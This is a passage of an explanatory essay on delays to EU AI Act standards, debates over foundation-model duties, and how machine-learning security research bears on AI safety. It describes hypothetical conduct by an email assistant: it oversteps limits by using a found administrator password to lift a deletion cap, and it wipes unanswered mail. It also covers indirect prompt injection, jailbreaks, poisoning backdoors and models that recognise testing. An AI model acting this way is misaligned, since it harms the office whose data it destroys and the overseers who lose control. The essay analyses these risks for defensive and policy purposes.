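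In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including appointing a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

The cybersecurity standard has reached the public draft stage, as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft was open for comments until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's page on it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is the closest answer so far to Biggio's "How?" It sets out steps for identifying weaknesses and threats, judging the risks, and choosing measures against each kind of attack that Article 15 names. It also has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming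 and acceptance criteria. Much of this matches what Biggio asked for in 2023 and ELSA's advice to start from a threat model.

The draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works, but it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may use another measure if it can justify the choice in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, though it leaves much to the company's judgement.

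A separate European standard on robustness in the Act's sense is further behind, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as its start date. Companies can already use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists it among the published standards. But the series is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies.

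Some critics also object to how the standards are developed. ELSA warned in 2023 that the Act placed "considerable faith" in standards and certification from bodies outside government, whose effectiveness and legitimacy nobody had established. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the process was still a concern three years later, when Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, pressed the Commission on its openness.

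The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. National governments gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

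| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives the EU more time and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Biggio's concern leads to a different worry, that sixteen extra months may be enough to finish a standard but won't necessarily produce a test that can distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

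The omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, Philip Haynes writes in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project. This provides some of the support for small firms that Biggio wanted. But less paperwork does not give a small firm the skill to attack its own model, and the testing tools on his list would help it more.

### Should the law regulate applications or models?

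Biggio urged the deputies to regulate applications of AI, such as misinformation campaigns and large-scale cyberattacks, and not the technology itself. By the technology he meant foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks.

His research offers another argument for this view, though he did not make it in the slides. Whether a model is robust depends on the threat model, and a general-purpose model has more than one. A company that uses it to rank CVs faces different attackers from one that uses it to summarise medical records. Regulators can therefore define robustness requirements more easily for each application than for the underlying model.

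The question was delaying the whole law at the time. Germany, France and Italy had proposed to exempt foundation models from regulation entirely. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* opposed the exemption. Supporters of the exemption said that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, and the institute answered that AI differs from other products and that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access to their models. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a letter in which another group of researchers and campaigners backed a compromise that would put obligations on foundation models. The compromise came from Spain, which then chaired the negotiations between governments.

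The case for duties on models is strong where the weakness is in the model itself. ELSA's agenda says that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so text from an untrusted source can take control of them. A small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model can add checks around this weakness but can't fix it. The agenda also warns that it will be hard to ensure a system is safe when its components can't be inspected. Biggio's own examples also support duties on models. People who run misinformation campaigns will not submit to a conformity assessment, but a regulator can find the company that made their model.

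The final Act regulates both. Providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

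These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. By then, ELSA researchers had been advising the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on implementing the Act, according to Engel.

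General-purpose models raise the same measurement problem. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for them, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Instead, it points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can therefore punish companies for inadequate testing before anyone has agreed what counts as adequate.

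### Open-source models

Biggio also told the deputies that the law should not hinder open-source models, which anyone can download, study and modify. He feared that limiting them would leave everyone else, including Europe, far behind the big technology companies. He considered open development and research essential to trust in AI.

ELSA's agenda also supports openness, calling it "not negotiable". It cites cryptography, where experts have long published their algorithms so that others can look for flaws. It warns that a company that offers a model only through its own servers can see everything its customers send, and that Europe could come to depend on such companies.

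Others in the field also lobbied for open source. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that new rules for foundation models could stifle open research. ELLIS, the research network on which ELSA builds, supported another LAION letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). It compared open models to the Linux operating system, whose many users find and fix flaws quickly.

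The comparison with Linux holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Open models help researchers like Biggio, whose most informative tests follow a model's gradients and so need access to its inner workings, but attackers can compute those gradients too. Programmers can usually correct a faulty line of code in Linux, but nobody knows how to remove a neural network's general weakness to adversarial examples.

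The opposing case is about misuse. In an article published days after negotiators agreed on the Act, Verfassungsblog (2023) accepted that open models counterbalance monopolies but argued that beyond a certain level of capability, the risks outweigh the benefits. Users can remove a downloaded model's safety features and use it to write malware or plan terrorism. The article suggested 10^23 operations as one possible threshold, a hundredth of the Act's figure. The Mozilla Foundation took a middle position. It proposed basic duties for all foundation models, though open-source developers could apply for waivers from some of them.

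The final Act is fairly close to Mozilla's proposal. It exempts open-source models from most of the documentation duties, though their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A model that poses systemic risk gets no exemption, even if it is open-source. Biggio therefore got most of what he wanted for smaller open models, but developers of the largest ones have the same duties as developers of closed models.

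## How does machine-learning security bear on wider AI safety?

AI security deals only with deliberate attacks, while AI safety is the prevention of any harm from AI systems. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models go beyond security because a model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it.

An invented email assistant shows the difference. It runs on a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can read, send and delete an office's mail. It could go wrong in several ways:

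- A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards a confidential contract.
- A supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, and the assistant pays the wrong amount.
- A manager asks for an empty inbox by Friday, and the assistant deletes all the unanswered mail.

Only the stranger is an attacker. The supplier's invoice is genuine but differs from the training data. The inbox assistant read everything correctly but pursued the wrong goal. Alignment is the work of making systems pursue the goals people intend.

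### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

Biggio's research covers attacks like the stranger's and, to some extent, accidents like the supplier's. In the robustness chapter of its agenda, which draws on the Cagliari group's report, ELSA treats hostile and unfamiliar inputs together because both differ from the model's training data. It wants developers to test for both, but natural examples take time to collect, and software often cannot detect that an input is unfamiliar. For self-driving cars, ELSA planned to score vision systems on how well they handle sun glare, dirty sensors, new cities, new cameras and unknown objects, and on how well they estimate their own uncertainty.

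A good uncertainty estimate lets a system pass doubtful cases to a person. One method ELSA mentions, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a program labels skin photographs as harmless or suspicious. Its developers run it on several hundred labelled photographs that it did not train on and record the error score of each photograph's correct label. They then set a limit that 90% of those scores fall within. For a new photograph, the program returns every label whose score is within the limit. This set will contain the correct label about 90% of the time. If it contains both labels, a doctor looks at the photograph.

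The 90% figure holds only if the new photographs come from the same source as the labelled ones. It can fail when a clinic buys a different camera or someone alters the pictures. Biggio's *Publications* page lists two papers, written with Emanuele Ledda and others, on attacks against uncertainty estimates. An attacker can keep a dangerous case away from the doctor by making the program falsely confident, or flood the doctor with harmless cases by making it falsely unsure. The same page lists work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Demontis and colleagues included reliable classification of such inputs among the lab's plans in 2023. The lab has also studied how criminals could use AI for scams, where the danger comes from the user and the AI does what that user wants.

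None of this addresses the emptied inbox. An uncertainty estimate measures a model's confidence in its answer, and the assistant may have high confidence that deleting the mail will empty the inbox.

Biggio's remarks on language models are brief. His TEDx slides list attacks on them as a problem beyond adversarial examples. The slides cite 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who used gradients to find text that made safety-trained chatbots answer harmful requests. ELLIS lists him as a speaker at a summer school on secure and safe foundation models, but none of the papers from 2019 to 2025 on his publications page has language models, AI agents or alignment in its title. In an undated endorsement on the website of Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI, he again warns about attackers, saying that AI "may become the weakest link in the security chain". Searches in English and Italian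 found no statement by him on superintelligence or human extinction.

### Why language models are hard to secure

ELSA's agenda covers language models in more detail. Biggio co-edited it, but its discussion of language models rests largely on research at CISPA, especially a 2023 paper by Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and colleagues, so it is better evidence of the network's views than of Biggio's.

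ELSA argues that chatbots cannot reliably tell instructions from data, or trusted text from untrusted text, because they learn to follow instructions. Security researchers have known about this kind of weakness for decades. On a badly written website, a visitor can type a database command into the surname box, and the database will run it. Programmers can fix this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a manager's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text.

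At first, people who manipulated a chatbot in this way usually affected only their own conversations. Once companies connected models to search engines and other software, an outsider could plant instructions in a web page for somebody else's model to read. Abdelnabi and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and used it successfully against Microsoft's Bing Chat.

ELSA compared the companies' defences to the game "Whack-A-Mole", because new attacks kept appearing after developers fixed old ones. It also saw drawbacks in the alternatives and found it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution". A second model could remove instructions from incoming text, but a model capable enough to recognise disguised instructions might follow them, and a simpler one might miss them. A supervising model that never receives the incoming text avoids this problem. It might catch a scam in the assistant's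 output, but it could easily miss a false summary because it has no access to the original.

The weakness has outlasted the models of 2023, and *Agentic AI and Security*, a later guide for software developers, still treats it as fundamental. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three can leak secrets to a stranger. Developers can prevent that leak by removing any one of them, for example by requiring a person to approve every message that leaves the office. This greatly reduces what a stranger can gain by manipulating the model, although the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

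In 2023, ELSA wrote that the debate about alignment and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work people can do) deserved attention, then turned to the "imminent risks of the current technology". Its researchers have since moved closer to that debate. Angelov's slides list a panel on "Loss of Control" at an EU AI Office workshop among the network's policy work. The slides also list a follow-on proposal for a doctoral network called ELLE, which has since won €4.5 million in EU funding. ELLE will train 15 researchers on subjects including adversarial robustness and alignment, according to AImageLab (2026), one of its partners.

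### What attacks reveal about alignment

Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Users then find wording, known as a jailbreak, that still gets the harmful answer. A jailbreak shows that the training made the behaviour less likely in response to ordinary requests but did not remove it.

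ELSA's agenda cites a theoretical result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues that generalises this point. Under their assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some long enough prompt will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rare therefore does not protect against someone who searches for that prompt. Real models may not fit the assumptions, and ELSA considered it an open question whether attacks or defences would prevail in practice.

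Jailbreaks are evidence about how far developers can rely on safety training. If unusual wording can make safety training fail, an unusual situation might do the same, and such situations can arise without an attacker. Jailbreaks do not show that a model has harmful goals of its own.

Poisoning bears on alignment differently, because tampered training data can plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an overview that Biggio co-wrote, explains why a backdoor is hard to notice. The user accepts a model if it does well on test data, and a model with a backdoor does well on any input that lacks the trigger. The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the model, which only has to be flexible enough to learn both its real task and the hidden one. The overview is about classifiers, but large language models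 are more than flexible enough to learn two tasks.

Cinà and colleagues recommend several protections, including letting only trusted people change the training data. That is hardly possible for a language model whose developers collect text from all over the internet. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, the amount of text might itself offer protection.

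Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

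About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack at every dataset size. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the distribution of the poisoned documents. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

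More clean data therefore does not dilute the poison, at least at these sizes. Today's leading models are much larger, and the main experiments planted only a simple behaviour, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code for one customer, might take more documents to plant or might not survive later training. Even so, Souly and colleagues give developers a good reason to check where their data comes from.

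The result matters for alignment even if nobody ever poisons a leading model. Some alignment researchers fear that, because ordinary training rewards good behaviour only where someone is checking, it could accidentally produce a model that passes its tests but behaves differently in some situations, as a backdoored model does. Developers would face much the same detection problem in both cases. Researchers can test their detection methods by planting a backdoor with a known trigger and checking whether the methods find it.

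### Harm without an attacker

Security research can't prevent every harmful action, since some involve no attacker. Suppose the manager asks the email assistant to empty the inbox, but the mail server allows only 100 deletions a day. The assistant finds an administrator's password in an old email, uses it to lift the limit, and deletes the rest.

Nobody tampered with the assistant's training data or faked or altered its inputs. A model with perfect robust accuracy, which no altered input could fool, might do the same thing.

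Familiar security measures could still reduce the damage, because limits on access work against a misbehaving model for the same reason they work against an intruder. The office could keep passwords out of the mail the assistant reads, or require a second person to approve any change to the server's settings.

A capable model could do more serious harm if it consistently pursued a goal its developers did not intend. A model's clean record is weak evidence against this risk. It may have done no serious harm because its training and safeguards work, or only because it could not yet do much. In the latter case, its record gives no reason to expect a more capable successor to be safe.

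Better defences against hostile prompts would not show which explanation is right, because they do not reveal how a model behaves without such prompts.

### Worst-case testing without an attacker

A security researcher can reply that worst-case testing is useful here too. The tester looks for any situation in which the system misbehaves, and the failure is worth knowing about whether or not an attacker would cause it. For the spam filter, robustness meant the correct label after every allowed change to a message. For a system that takes actions, the matching condition is

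h(s) = 0 for every situation s in S,

where S is the set of situations that the system could meet, and h(s) is 1 if its action in situation s does harm and 0 if not. The condition does not mention an attacker.

This reply works well for systems that pursue goals. A fault that occurs once in a billion cases may be tolerable if only random accidents can trigger it. But an attacker searches for such faults, and a system that tries one method after another to finish its task may also find them. The invented assistant found one when it came across the administrator's password. Developers who ask what an intruder could do with a model's access to the internet will therefore also learn much of what the model could do by itself.

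The difficulty is specifying h and S. People can usually agree whether a message is spam, but whether deleting an email does harm depends on what the manager wanted and what the email said. Testers must define harm before they can search for it automatically. The set of situations also becomes enormous once a system can browse the web for hours, and someone has to think to include cases such as an old email containing a password.

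Hidden behaviour is harder still to find. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible triggers. Gradients may give little help if the model behaves normally until the whole phrase appears. A model that can recognise when it is being tested creates a similar problem, because testers cannot fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

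For these failures, worst-case testing can prove that a system is unsafe but rarely that it is safe. Restricting what the system can do is often more dependable. If the email assistant's account has no permission to delete mail permanently, neither a stranger's trick nor a misguided attempt to empty the inbox can destroy the mail. But such a limit works only if the system cannot get around it, and a more capable system is more likely to find a way.
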